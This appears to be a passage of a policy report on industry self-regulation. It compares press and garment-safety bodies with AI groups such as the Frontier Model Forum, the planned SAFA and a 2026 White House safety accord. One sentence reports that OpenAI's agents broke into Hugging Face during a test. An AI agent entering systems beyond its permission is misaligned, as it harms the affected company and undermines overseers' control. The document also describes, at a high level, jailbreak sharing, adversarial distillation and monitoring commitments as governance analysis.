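In a replacement, a new body takes over the old one's members or its work. The PCC did this in 1991, when trade associations moved the national newspapers to it as a group under a government deadline. The garment Council did it in 2020 by taking on the Accord's staff and procedures. In both cases someone who could speak for many firms negotiated the transfer, so each firm didn't have to arrange its own move. The PCC's gain in membership was greater than the Council's gain in independence, and neither change gave the inspectors or complaints staff much new power over firms.

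The 2007 merger that created FINRA in the securities industry combined two working bodies, which did not happen in either sequence. Membership was already compulsory, so dealers could not use the merger to leave the system. The Accord and the Alliance shared some factories and could also have merged, but the Accord was a binding contract with unions and the Alliance was not. A merger would have required the Alliance's companies to sign the kind of contract they had avoided, or the unions to give theirs up.

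Bodies coexist when they work side by side without undercutting each other. The Accord and the Alliance managed this for five years because their members were mostly on different continents, both made factories' orders depend on repairs, and they shared factories. The International Accord and the Council instead coexist by dividing the work.

A body splits into rivals when its former members disagree about what should replace it, as happened after 2011. Publishers who feared state influence chose IPSO, smaller ones chose Impress, and a few newspapers relied on their own procedures. The split lasted because the government never brought section 40 into force, so publishers lost nothing by choosing an unapproved regulator. If it had, IPSO would have had to seek approval or let its members face the extra legal costs.

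### Whether a new body takes the place of enforcement

Critics of self-regulation suspect that industries set up new bodies to avoid enforcing the old rules. If so, firms would announce a new body when demands for punishment are strongest, keep control of its money and rules, and leave its new powers unused. The British press did all three. The Press Complaints Commission (PCC) appeared when Parliament was close to legislating, a board of senior newspaper figures funded it, and editors wrote its code. Its successor, the Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO), went more than a decade without imposing a fine.

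Leveson described a cycle in which a crisis brings public pressure, the press makes limited reforms, and behaviour improves briefly before deteriorating until the next crisis. Harker, Street and Cross (2016) dispute this history in *‘Moving in concentric circles’?*, arguing that Leveson used the idea of a cycle to justify a break with the past and that the politics of earlier inquiries were more complicated. According to an article summary in The Political Quarterly, those inquiries helped to create a new regulator and drew attention to invasions of privacy, although the changes still depended on self-regulation.

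An industry can also avoid enforcement without founding a new body, and much of Leveson's own evidence concerns reforms inside the PCC. In 2009 Buscombe ordered an independent review of how the PCC worked, but the industry refused to let it consider funding, independence or sanctions. The review made 75 recommendations, including new names for the official and panel that reviewed how the PCC handled complaints.

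The Press Complaints Commission (PCC) could not have chosen strict enforcement instead of replacement. It lacked the powers to enforce much until somebody changed the institution, and the publishers who would have had to grant those powers could leave.

Bangladesh gives less support to the suspicion that companies replace a body to escape the work it requires. The Council took over the Accord's unfinished repair plans instead of starting again, and published inspection results let outsiders see which factories were late. The unions also kept a contract with the brands that did not depend on the factory owners' goodwill. Slower repairs after 2020 are a reason for concern, but they don't show that the companies created the Council for that reason. The press had no comparable contract with the people its reporting harmed, and when the government abandoned section 40, nobody outside the industry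 could make the large publishers join a stricter regulator.

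## The record of AI industry bodies from 2016 to 2026

AI companies have been setting up industry bodies for ten years, and so far each new one has operated alongside the earlier ones. Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI in September 2016. It also admitted universities, charities and campaign groups, and the founders promised them as many board seats as the companies had. Members endorsed a few general principles. The Partnership carried out no inspections and had no penalties, so joining committed a company to very little.

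Two members left the Partnership on AI in 2020. Baidu had been its only Chinese company, so its departure left a large part of the world's AI industry outside. Access Now, a digital-rights group, resigned that October and wrote that it had not seen the Partnership change its corporate members' attitudes. Access Now develops no AI, so its resignation didn't reduce the Partnership's coverage of the industry, but the companies lost one of the critics who distinguished the Partnership from a trade association.

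### Six members since May 2024

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) on 26 July 2023. Earlier that month, they and three other companies had made voluntary safety commitments to the White House, including one to establish or join a forum for sharing information. Founding the FMF was one way to keep that promise. Futurism's *Extracurricular Clubhouse* called the FMF mostly symbolic because the government couldn't enforce its rules, and noted that Meta and xAI were not members.

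Amazon and Meta joined the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) in May 2024, bringing it to six member firms, and the membership has not grown since. *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (Meserole, 2026) lists the same six. Meserole, the FMF's executive director, gave this testimony to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives in June 2026.

The FMF's admission criteria go further than the Partnership's principles. An applicant must show that it can build or deploy frontier models, publicly acknowledge that these models endanger public safety, and publish its guidelines for assessing and reducing the dangers. It must also support outside evaluations of its models and take part in the FMF's workshops. But each firm writes its own guidelines, so the criteria, like Responsible Care's codes, don't specify what results a firm must achieve.

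Which models count as "frontier" changes over time. The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* defines a frontier model, for membership purposes, as a general-purpose model that outperforms every other model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months. Suppose the best model widely deployed in January 2025 scores 60 on the relevant tests. In January 2026, a developer whose new model scores 70 qualifies, even if the leading company has just released one that scores 90. A year later, the 90-point model has been in use for 12 months, so the same developer needs to beat 90. The Forum chose this definition to include more firms than those with the best models. The membership criteria are worded as duties of "member firms", so they may continue to apply after admission, but they include no schedule for rechecking whether members meet them.

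Several prominent developers are absent from the FMF. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a panel of independent experts grades nine leading AI companies. Four of them belong to the FMF. The other five are xAI (now SpaceXAI) in the United States, Mistral in France, and Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai in China. Amazon and Microsoft, which the index leaves out, are also members, so the FMF has six of these 11 developers, or 55%. Its share by capability could be quite different, and its share of risk is unknown.

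The FMF has announced no rejected applications, so the five may have applied unsuccessfully, decided they wouldn't qualify, or had no interest in joining. At least one of them, xAI, meets part of the criteria on paper. Its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) sets out how it handles catastrophic risks from its Grok models, which is close to what the FMF asks its members to publish.

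### A small budget and a research fund

Members' fees fund the FMF. Its operating revenue was $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025). If the six firms paid equal shares, each paid about $500,000 in 2025. A fee of that size is unlikely to keep out any company that can afford to train a frontier model. But $3 million wouldn't pay for many inspections like those INPO carries out at nuclear plants.

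Representatives of the six members make up the FMF's operating board. According to the Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, the plan at the 2023 launch was for an advisory board to guide the FMF's strategy, but *Our mission* describes only the operating board. Outsiders therefore have less formal influence in the FMF than they had in the Partnership on AI, or than unions have in Bangladesh's garment safety council.

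The founders also contributed to a separate $12 million AI Safety Fund, which began in late 2023. Several philanthropic donors contributed too, including Schmidt Sciences and the investor Jaan Tallinn. The first round of grants gave $4 million to 12 recipients. A second, in November 2025, gave more than $5.2 million to 11. The Meridian Institute, a non-profit, managed the fund until the institute began closing down in 2025, and the FMF then took over.

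One grant helped SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, build a 322-question test of whether a model can help someone solve practical problems in virus research. Some questions include photographs and micrographs from laboratory work. Another grant paid for about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats, which the developers were withholding while reviewers considered whether releasing them would be dangerous.

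Research of this kind is close to a best-shot good, so six rich companies and some donors can supply it without recruiting anyone else. The four founding companies paid into the fund. Amazon and Meta are not among its listed supporters, but that matters little if the tests are good.

### Threat reports for members and publications for everyone

The FMF's outputs include both club goods and public goods.

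| Output | Who can use it | Kind of good |
|---|---|---|
| Reports of threats, flaws and dangerous capabilities | Members | Club good |
| Guidance and test data on prompts with both harmless and harmful uses | Members, with plans to share more | Club good for now |
| 18 issue briefs and five technical reports by July 2026 | Anyone | Public good |
| SecureBio's virology test | Safety teams, regulators and academic researchers | Restricted, but not to members |

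The count of briefs and reports comes from Frontier Model Forum's *Publications*. The briefs and reports cover subjects such as testing models before release, securing AI agents and deciding when a model's biology capabilities require extra safeguards. Outsiders that adopt this advice are free-riding, but a safety body should want them to, because a competitor that copies good practice becomes less dangerous.

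The private reports give firms a better reason to join. Under the March 2025 agreement, which all six firms have signed, members can tell one another about "jailbreaks" (prompts that get round a model's safeguards), attempts to break into their systems, and signs that a model could help with weapons or cyberattacks. The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 *Progress Update* says that the firms have shared information in all three categories, including collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum used the agreement to prepare guidance and test data on requests that could serve either research or an attack.

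This is better than an agreement that nobody used, but the update doesn't show how many reports the members exchanged, how quickly they sent them, or whether all six contributed. Sharing is voluntary, so a firm could read the others' reports and send none of its own without breaking the agreement. The FMF also says that the information helped members make their models safer, which is plausible, but its own statement is the only evidence.

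The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) keeps this exchange separate from compulsory reporting. Its slides for a workshop at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), distinguish the continuous exchange of safety knowledge from a formal notice to the authorities after an incident. The FMF takes no part in compulsory notices, and it warns against designing an exchange that accidentally triggers a legal duty to report. As with INPO's confidential reports, the public has to trust that members act on what they learn.

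In the February update, the FMF said it intended to try sharing with non-members, beginning with other frontier AI companies. This would make joining less attractive, because an outsider could get some of the warnings without paying the fees or passing the admission test. It would also get warnings to firms that lack them, which matters because a jailbreak that works on one company's model may well work on another's. The safety gain probably outweighs the lost incentive, because there is no evidence yet that access to the reports attracts members. Only two firms have joined since the founding, both before the agreement existed.

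Sharing information may not help much against adversarial distillation, a threat that Meserole stressed to Congress. In adversarial distillation, a developer trains its own model on a stronger model's answers, against the terms of service. The new model gains much of the stronger one's ability but not its safeguards, so if the developer releases it, anybody can misuse it. Members can warn one another about accounts that seem to be doing this, but they can't make the copying firm follow their rules. Meserole also asked for clearer guidance on what firms may share under antitrust and export-control law. Export controls could make it harder to bring in the Chinese developers than the American or French ones.

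### No sign of a power to expel

The FMF's membership criteria and the description of its governance include no procedure for punishing or expelling a member. The FMF may have an unpublished procedure, but it doesn't seem to have used one. All six firms that ever joined were still members in June 2026, and the FMF's list of news and publications up to July 2026 mentions no warning, suspension or expulsion.

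The lack of sanctions is easier to judge now that some members have changed their promises. *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, July 2026) reported that, according to the AI Safety Index's reviewers, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development. All four are in the FMF (DeepMind through its owner, Google).

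They may not have broken the FMF's rules. The criteria require a safety review that could delay or suspend a model's *deployment*, and a company can keep such a review while dropping a promise to stop *developing* more powerful models. Admitting a firm based on its record does little to make it maintain that record afterwards, and any board made up of the members would find it hard to punish four of the six for moving in the same direction.

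Members also promise at least three years of financial support. If the period began when each firm joined, the founders' obligation ended in July 2026 and Amazon's and Meta's will end in May 2027. The founders may therefore already be free to leave. Three of them are planning a separate Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

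### Scores on the 2023 White House commitments

Judging by public documents, members have at least kept more of their public promises than outsiders. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies that signed the White House commitments. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company pays people who report flaws in its AI systems. Two researchers independently scored each company from what it had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on about three-quarters of the scores and settled the rest in discussion with their colleagues.

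| Group | Companies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| FMF members | 6 | 74.4% |
| Other signatories | 10 | 40.7% |
| Signed in July 2023 | 7 | 69.0% |
| Signed in September 2023 | 8 | 44.6% |
| Signed in July 2024 (Apple) | 1 | 13.3% |

OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%. The lowest-scoring FMF members, Amazon and Meta, each had 66.7%, while the highest-scoring non-member, IBM, had 53.3%. This gap alone does not show that the FMF raised its members' scores.

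The scoring partly rewards membership itself, but this accounts for little of the gap between members and outsiders. Seven companies earned the indicator for belonging to a forum that shares information about risks, largely because they were in the FMF. If those seven were all six members and one outsider, removing the indicator would leave averages of about 74% for members and 42% for outsiders, narrowing the gap from 34 points to 32.

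Separating membership from early signing is much harder. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 were the six FMF members and Inflection, so comparing members with non-members is nearly the same as comparing early signatories with later ones. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business already fitted the commitments better. Inflection, the only early signatory outside the FMF, scored 36.7%, lower than the average for companies that signed in September. This is weak evidence that membership explains the difference, because Microsoft had hired Inflection's founders and most of its staff in March 2024, which could easily explain a poor record by that December.

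Timing also counts against a large effect of membership. The FMF's main exclusive benefit, its information-sharing agreement, dates from March 2025 and its first technical report from April 2025, both after the scores' cut-off date. By the end of 2024 the FMF had published eight issue briefs, but outsiders could read those too. Meetings among the members might still have influenced them before the cut-off.

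The scores also measure disclosure, so a company that took a precaution but published nothing about it got a zero. Some commitments didn't suit every signatory. A firm that mostly builds products on other companies' models, for example, has little reason to describe how it guards its own. This mismatch probably lowers the outsiders' scores, though the watermarking commitment has the opposite effect, because companies that make no audio or images satisfied it automatically.

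Theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, is close to a weakest-link problem. Only five companies earned any points for protecting their weights, all of them FMF members, and none earned full marks. Meta, the sixth member, scored zero, but it was giving away the weights of its main models at the time, so it had little need to protect them from theft. It is difficult to tell whether the other companies that scored zero had weak security or were sensibly keeping their defences secret, since a detailed account could help a thief.

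### Safety frameworks after Seoul

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies each agreed to publish a framework by the next summit, in France in February 2025. The frameworks were to set out the level at which the company would consider risks from its models intolerable and what it would do to stay below that level. Four more companies signed later. In 2025, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, listed 12 companies with published frameworks. The list included all six members of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) but only six of the other 14 signatories: Cohere, G42, Magic, Naver, Nvidia and xAI.

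The FMF's admission rule could produce this difference without changing any company's behaviour. Members have to publish guidelines for handling the most serious risks, so they are more likely to have a framework. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had also published their frameworks before the Seoul summit.

The FMF may have helped firms that never joined. In November 2024, three months before the deadline, it published a brief on what a framework should contain, which any signatory could have used. If some of the six non-members did, comparing them with members understates the FMF's effect. Researchers studying Responsible Care face the same problem if it pushed non-members to cut their pollution.

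Legal requirements have since become another possible reason for companies to publish frameworks. xAI states that the December 2025 version of its framework complies with California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. When a law applies to a company whether or not it belongs to the FMF, the existence of a framework no longer shows much about whether the company keeps voluntary promises. Any effect of membership would have to appear in what the frameworks require and whether companies follow them.

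### The 2026 index

The Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 index also puts FMF members ahead. It uses the American grade scale, from 4 for an A to 0 for an F. Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index*. eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) gives OpenAI 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01. Meta was fourth. Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai, which ranked next, are outside the FMF, as are the three companies that failed, xAI (0.65), DeepSeek (0.47) and Mistral (0.33).

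However, the index separated members from outsiders less cleanly in the previous edition. Axios reports that xAI, an outsider, had ranked fourth and Meta, a member, sixth. Neither company joined or left the FMF between the two editions, so a change in membership doesn't explain why Meta rose two places and xAI fell three.

The comparison also mixes membership with nationality. All the FMF's members are American and four of the five graded outsiders are not, so companies that publish for a different audience, under different laws, may look worse in a ranking based partly on public documents. xAI is the only American outsider, and one company is too few to support a firm conclusion. The index also leaves out two of the FMF's six members. Finally, the scores combine risk testing with matters such as governance and transparency, and, as eWEEK points out, they don't certify how safely any model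 works in use.

A difference-in-differences comparison would be a better test, but only Amazon and Meta have joined since the FMF began. With two cases, even a carefully scored result could easily be coincidence. If xAI or Mistral joined, that would add a third case, and it would be useful to have a detailed record of the firm's practices from before it joined.

### Added beside the Partnership

Of the four outcomes of succession, the FMF and the Partnership on AI are a case of coexistence. The Partnership kept its members and continued its work, and the FMF's founders said in their launch announcement that they would look for ways to support it. Four of the FMF's six members (Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft) were founders of the Partnership. They used the FMF for a narrower subject, the gravest dangers from the most capable models, and to exchange information they would not want to send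 to a hundred organisations.

The change still disadvantaged outsiders. The companies could now discuss severe risks in a body run entirely by their own representatives, without first reaching agreement with the campaigners and academics on the Partnership's board. They had good reasons to keep information about jailbreaks and cyber threats confidential, but those reasons are weaker for decisions about admission criteria or about a member whose safety practices decline.

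The AI Alliance, which IBM and Meta launched in December 2023 with more than 50 founding members, promotes open-source models and open research. It does some work on safety tools, but firms join to support openness, so it would be a mistake to count its members as covered by safety rules. The same applies to the Agentic AI Foundation (2026), which promotes open standards for AI agents and reported 305 members less than a year after its launch. Membership in either body is not much evidence of how readily many firms would accept costly restrictions.

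Meta helped found both the Partnership and the AI Alliance, and joined the FMF five months after the Alliance began. A company can easily belong to several bodies when their requirements conflict little. Members would face a harder choice if a body set binding limits on what they could release, particularly a member that wanted to give its models away.

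## The 2026 plan for a new AI standards body and the developers outside it

Members of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) write their own safety guidelines, and the Forum has no visible way to punish a member that ignores them. In 2026 three of its members, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, began planning a second body, with the working name Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), that would set common standards for the most capable models. Meta rejects the idea, and developers of open models, which anyone can download and modify, may have to follow rules that three large competitors wrote.

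### From Hassabis's proposal to talks among three companies

Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body in July 2026. *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) describes a US-led organisation that would vet frontier models before release and slow the industry down if necessary. It would be modelled on FINRA, which regulates American securities dealers. *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reports that Hassabis thought it could be either a public-private partnership or a self-regulatory organisation. The choice matters for membership because the law requires brokers to join FINRA, and a purely private AI body would have no such law behind it.

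The three companies first wanted a body with federal oversight, and the White House drafted an executive order. The order stalled, and accounts differ on why. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, writes that it failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. The Chinese financial journalist 李, in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, blames public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Both accounts could be right, since two powerful chief executives might well have turned officials against the order. 李 adds that the White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government went any further. If so, the companies are designing a private body partly because the plan for federal oversight stalled.

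The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported OpenAI's confirmation on 15 September that it was working with the other two companies on the body. Three days earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published an essay arguing that the industry should slow down. But the talks had already begun, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*.

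Much of what the press has reported about SAFA comes from people who did not give their names.

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| Hassabis proposed a US-backed body on the FINRA model | His own public proposal |
| OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working on a standards body | OpenAI, on the record |
| The talks began before Amodei's essay | Unnamed sources |
| A draft executive order stalled | Unnamed sources |
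| SAFA's name, functions, candidates for its leadership and launch date | Unnamed sources |
| Meta will probably be outside the first round of assessments | Unnamed sources |

Several outlets repeated the claims in the last four rows, but they mostly retold The Information's reporting, so their agreement adds little evidence. Stan notes that her own publication had not verified the story.

### What SAFA would do

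The Information reported on 24 September that the three companies hoped to launch SAFA by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. According to 李, SAFA would support outside testing of models before release and set rules for reporting safety and security incidents. It would also define how developers should carry out their existing voluntary promises, and accredit independent auditors.

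Defining the promises could be the most useful of these tasks. A company may promise to delay a model if the risk is too high, but an auditor can't check whether it kept that promise until somebody decides which test results show too much risk. If each company decides for itself, two firms can make the same promise and release models with very different risks.

Accreditation would create a common list of approved auditors, making it harder for a company that chooses and pays its own auditor to find a lenient one. It wouldn't remove the problem entirely, since SAFA's members would presumably finance the organisation that approves the auditors.

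The working group has not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. The US government does some testing through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. ETV Bharat reports that people in the industry doubt whether CAISI has enough money and technical expertise to test increasingly complex models. 李 reports that some members of the working group want SAFA to run tests in addition to CAISI's, but that nobody has decided how the two would divide the work. Testing would need a much larger budget than the FMF's, which had $3 million in revenue in 2025.

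The candidates for chief executive or chair include Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump administration on AI, and Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden. Former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and the investor David Friedberg are also candidates. The possible scientific advisers are Beth Barnes, who founded the testing organisation METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI. Christiano also sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, so he would have a conflict of interest whenever SAFA assessed OpenAI. Some of these people had not heard from the working group when the report appeared.

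李 reports that SAFA's membership rules are undecided, and Stan reports that its enforcement powers are not public. These details matter most for coverage, and without them it is impossible to tell whether SAFA would be a strict club with a few members or a looser one intended to grow.

It is also unclear how SAFA would fit beside the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), which still produces its own standards. In late 2026 the FMF published a framework for rating jailbreaks that could help cyberattackers. It combines scores for how much capability a jailbreak unlocks, how broad that capability is, and how easy the jailbreak is to use and to discover. Outsiders can comment until 21 December. The announcement includes statements from all six FMF members except Meta, but this doesn't show that Meta has left.

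One person who had worked with the FMF told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by founding a new institution, and that this may not solve the problem. British newspapers have responded to public worry by founding new institutions more than once. SAFA's accredited auditors and incident rules would go beyond what the FMF does, but only if members face some consequence for failing an audit.

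### The position in December 2026

SAFA was due by early 2027 and had apparently not opened by the first days of December 2026. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article, sums up the eleven weeks after Amodei's essay as "no new laws, no real enforcement". The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026), published on 4 December, describes Hassabis's support for a new set of voluntary principles but does not mention that SAFA had launched.

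Hassabis gave up running Google's AI work in August and became chair of Google DeepMind, saying he would spend more time on policy. The principles he endorsed in December ask developers and the companies that use their models to share responsibility for foreseeable harms, but the drafters did not design them to shape future regulation.

By then the planners of SAFA were also asking for legislation. On 30 November Amodei published a second essay, which Portfolio's *Állami szabályozást és közös védőkorlátokat sürgetnek a vezető AI-cégek* (2026) summarises. He wants independent audits and compulsory risk assessments, even for models that a company uses only internally. Outside evaluators would work inside each laboratory with roughly the same access as employees, and the government could block training or release. He wants legislation because he thinks voluntary pledges fail if even one company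 breaks them.

That argument applies to SAFA too. Anthropic may see SAFA as a temporary measure, or as a way to write standards that Congress can later adopt. If Congress does nothing, SAFA's coverage will depend on persuading companies such as Meta to join.

### Meta's case for staying apart

Zuckerberg has rejected calls for industry-wide coordination on safety standards. According to ETV Bharat's summary, Meta's position is that no public or private body should govern AI and that each company should make sure its own products are safe. Zuckerberg has pointed to Meta's decision to delay its Muse model over safety and security concerns.

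There is a serious argument for developers staying outside the body, even if doing so looks like free-riding. A developer already has commercial reasons to be careful. If its model damages a hospital's computer systems, the hospital may sue, and other business customers will look for a more reliable supplier. Companies face lawsuits and lost customers when their models cause harm, whereas a standards body mostly checks whether they have followed its rules. In a field that changes every few months, those rules could soon be out of date, and a company might spend its safety budget on passing an obsolete test.

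Companies can also slow down without a common body, as Meta did when it delayed Muse. Anthropic, which wants common rules, recently pushed back its release schedule and delayed the start of its next model's training by six weeks, according to Ya Libnan. If the companies asking for coordination can slow down without it, Meta can reasonably ask what SAFA would add.

Separate decisions also protect against shared mistakes, because a flaw in a common test affects every company that uses it. A body run by three of the largest developers would also give them influence over their competitors. Portfolio reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI, who support common standards, also defend competition between companies and between countries as a check on concentrated power.

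### The costs of one firm's accident to others

Meta's argument works only if a developer bears most of the cost of its own accidents. Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer has a 1% chance each year of an accident that would cost $400 billion. The developer would lose $100 billion, its competitors $150 billion through lost customers and emergency restrictions, and the public $150 billion. A precaution that costs $1 billion a year would halve the chance of the accident.

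| Whose losses count | Expected yearly saving from the precaution | Worth $1 billion? |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's | $0.5 billion | No |
| The developer's and its competitors' | $1.25 billion | Yes |
| Everybody's | $2 billion | Yes |

A developer that considers only its own losses will not take the precaution, even though the total savings to the developer and its competitors would exceed the cost. Competition doesn't correct this, because customers can reward a company for a product that works well for them but have much less reason to pay for a lower chance of harming strangers.

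Liability can help. If courts made the developer compensate the public for its $150 billion in losses, the precaution would save the developer $1.25 billion, and the developer would pay for the precaution without joining any safety body. But this works only if the developer has the money and the victims can show whose model caused the harm. If an accident destroyed a company worth $120 billion, the company would lose no more than that, however much it owed, so the precaution would be worth only $0.6 billion to its owners. Competitors that lost business because the public had stopped trusting AI would probably have nobody to sue.

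During a test by OpenAI in July, its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. 李 writes that the incident made common standards seem more urgent, so it also affected developers that had nothing to do with it. In the nuclear industry, the Three Mile Island accident affected uninvolved companies on a far larger scale, hurting every utility's plans.

Ordinary accidents may affect competitors much less. In Barnett and King's study of chemical companies, an average accident cost other firms in the same line of business at most about 1% of their value. The reply to Meta is therefore strongest for rare disasters. Liability is also least effective in those cases, because no company could pay for all the damage.

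The Muse delay shows that Meta will accept some disadvantage for the sake of safety, but it doesn't settle the question either. A delay of a few weeks hurts a company much less than a delay of a year, particularly if competitors use that year to win its customers. Altman and Brockman want common standards so that cautious laboratories don't fall behind.

The reply establishes that one company's judgement about its own products isn't a reliable guide to how much safety everyone else needs. That applies to Google, OpenAI and Anthropic as much as to Meta. But none of this shows that Meta is less careful than SAFA's planners, because a company can stay outside and still do the work, as Lenox's loners do. It also doesn't show that SAFA is the right remedy, since better liability rules, compulsory insurance or a law could all make developers take more account of other people's losses.

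### Open models and the entry rules

SAFA would develop the benchmarks used to decide which models need an assessment. 李 reports that Meta and many developers of open models will probably be outside the first round, but could come under the standards later if their models become capable enough. They might then have to follow rules they had no part in writing. Some people in the industry fear that this would create a new barrier to entry.

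Compliance costs are one way SAFA could favor large developers. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, accused Amodei of "regulatory capture" over his proposals for legislation. Ya Libnan quoted Sacks as saying that large laboratories can absorb fixed costs, especially if they sell a single family of models, but that Amodei's plan does not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. The same complaint could apply to SAFA. If an assessment costs $5 million, that is 0.05% of annual revenue for a company that earns $10 billion a year and 25% for one that earns $20 million. A firm that adapts open models for many customers might also need many assessments.

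Another danger is a neutral-looking rule that open developers cannot follow. A company that runs its model on its own computers can watch for misuse, block an account or withdraw the model, but a developer that has published its model's weights cannot do any of this to copies on other people's machines. A requirement to monitor every user would therefore ban the most capable open models, whether or not that was its purpose.

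Exempting every open model would leave out some of the products that are hardest to control after release. People can remove an open model's safeguards, and most of the resulting damage may fall on strangers rather than the developer. Ya Libnan notes that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models for this reason, especially those that users can download and alter.

That is a reason to cover open models, but not to let three competitors decide how. A capability threshold would exempt most of the small custom models that concern Sacks, provided SAFA set it at dangerous abilities and didn't lower it to hinder competitors. Open developers could vote on the threshold, and SAFA could publish its reasons for each assessment, but the reported plan includes neither safeguard. Competitors that set rules for one another also face antitrust objections.

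### The White House accord

While the three companies were planning SAFA, the White House obtained a wider agreement. On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball describes it as a four-point plan that focuses on internal controls and independent audits. The agreement is voluntary and has no legal force.

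President Trump then set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force. The director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission lead it, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that it adopted its charter in mid-October. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force told developers to report incidents and warned that it would not tolerate a failure to take responsibility. These statements gave the task force no power to punish a company for breaking the accord.

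On 3 December the task force met the signatories and agreed on deadlines. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a report by the news site Semafor that the deadlines cover the accord's four central goals. The details CNA gives from the White House's statement correspond to four commitments.

| Commitment | Next step | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Announce a process for monitoring whether models behave as intended and stay out of systems they should not enter | 31 December 2026 |
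| | Have minimum internal standards in place | 31 January 2027 |
| An internal team | Form a team to monitor model safety | 31 December 2026 |
| An external auditor | Hire an auditor to monitor model safety | 31 December 2026 |
| An independent board committee | Aim to hold a meeting to review compliance with the accord | 31 January 2027 |

Dates make the accord easier to check. In January, anyone should be able to ask each of the six companies which auditor it has hired. But a company could meet every date with a lenient auditor and undemanding standards. The statement does not specify a minimum for the internal standards or a consequence for lateness, and the companies promised only to "aim" for the committee meeting.

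Timing is also a problem for SAFA, because the companies have to hire their auditors by the end of December, and SAFA may not have opened by then, let alone approved any auditors. The first audits may therefore follow methods that each company agrees with its own auditor. Once those contracts are in place, companies may resist a common standard that would make them change auditors. But if Meta later chose a SAFA-approved auditor, SAFA could influence Meta's safety checks even if Meta never joined.

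### Whether weaker terms won more members

All three companies planning SAFA signed the accord, along with Meta, Nvidia and xAI. Meta had opposed common safety standards days earlier. The accord lets each company set its own internal standards, which fits Meta's belief that each company should look after its own products. These weak terms plausibly made Meta's signature possible.

There are other explanations. The president asked for the commitments, and a company that depends on government contracts, permits or goodwill may suffer for refusing him. In the eight-firm model, that would be a penalty on outsiders, so the companies might have accepted somewhat stricter terms too. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, had publicly agreed with Amodei's call to slow down, so xAI may not have needed weak terms to sign. SAFA hasn't opened its membership, so Meta and the others haven't had the chance to turn it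 down formally.

The accord has more members than SAFA's initial three, but no more than the FMF. Microsoft and Amazon, both FMF members, have not signed, though they may not have been invited. In a laboratory experiment by Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm, halving what members had to contribute attracted no extra members, so weaker terms don't always increase membership.

A strict SAFA with three members could reduce risk as much as a looser accord with six, but the companies don't have to choose between them. If the accord cut risk by only 10%, and added nothing for companies already in SAFA, it would still make Meta, Nvidia and xAI slightly safer. But it would do harm if those three could use it to deflect demands for something stronger.

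The standards that companies must have in place by 31 January will be better evidence of the accord's effect. Its loose wording will have mattered little if Meta's standards are as strict as Anthropic's. But if each company only writes down what it already does, the companies will have signed because the accord required almost nothing of them.

### Which developers belong to what

The table compares twelve developers. A dash means there is no report of the company taking part. The FMF column shows membership as the FMF's director reported it to Congress in June 2026. The last column relies on AI Governance Handbook's *Frontier Models*, an undated online guide, so a dash there is weak evidence that a company has no agreement.

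| Developer | FMF | SAFA | White House accord | CAISI testing agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Member | Planning it | Signed | Yes |
| Google | Member | Planning it | Signed | Yes |
| OpenAI | Member | Planning it | Signed | Yes |
| Microsoft | Member | – | – | Yes |
| Amazon | Member | – | – | – |
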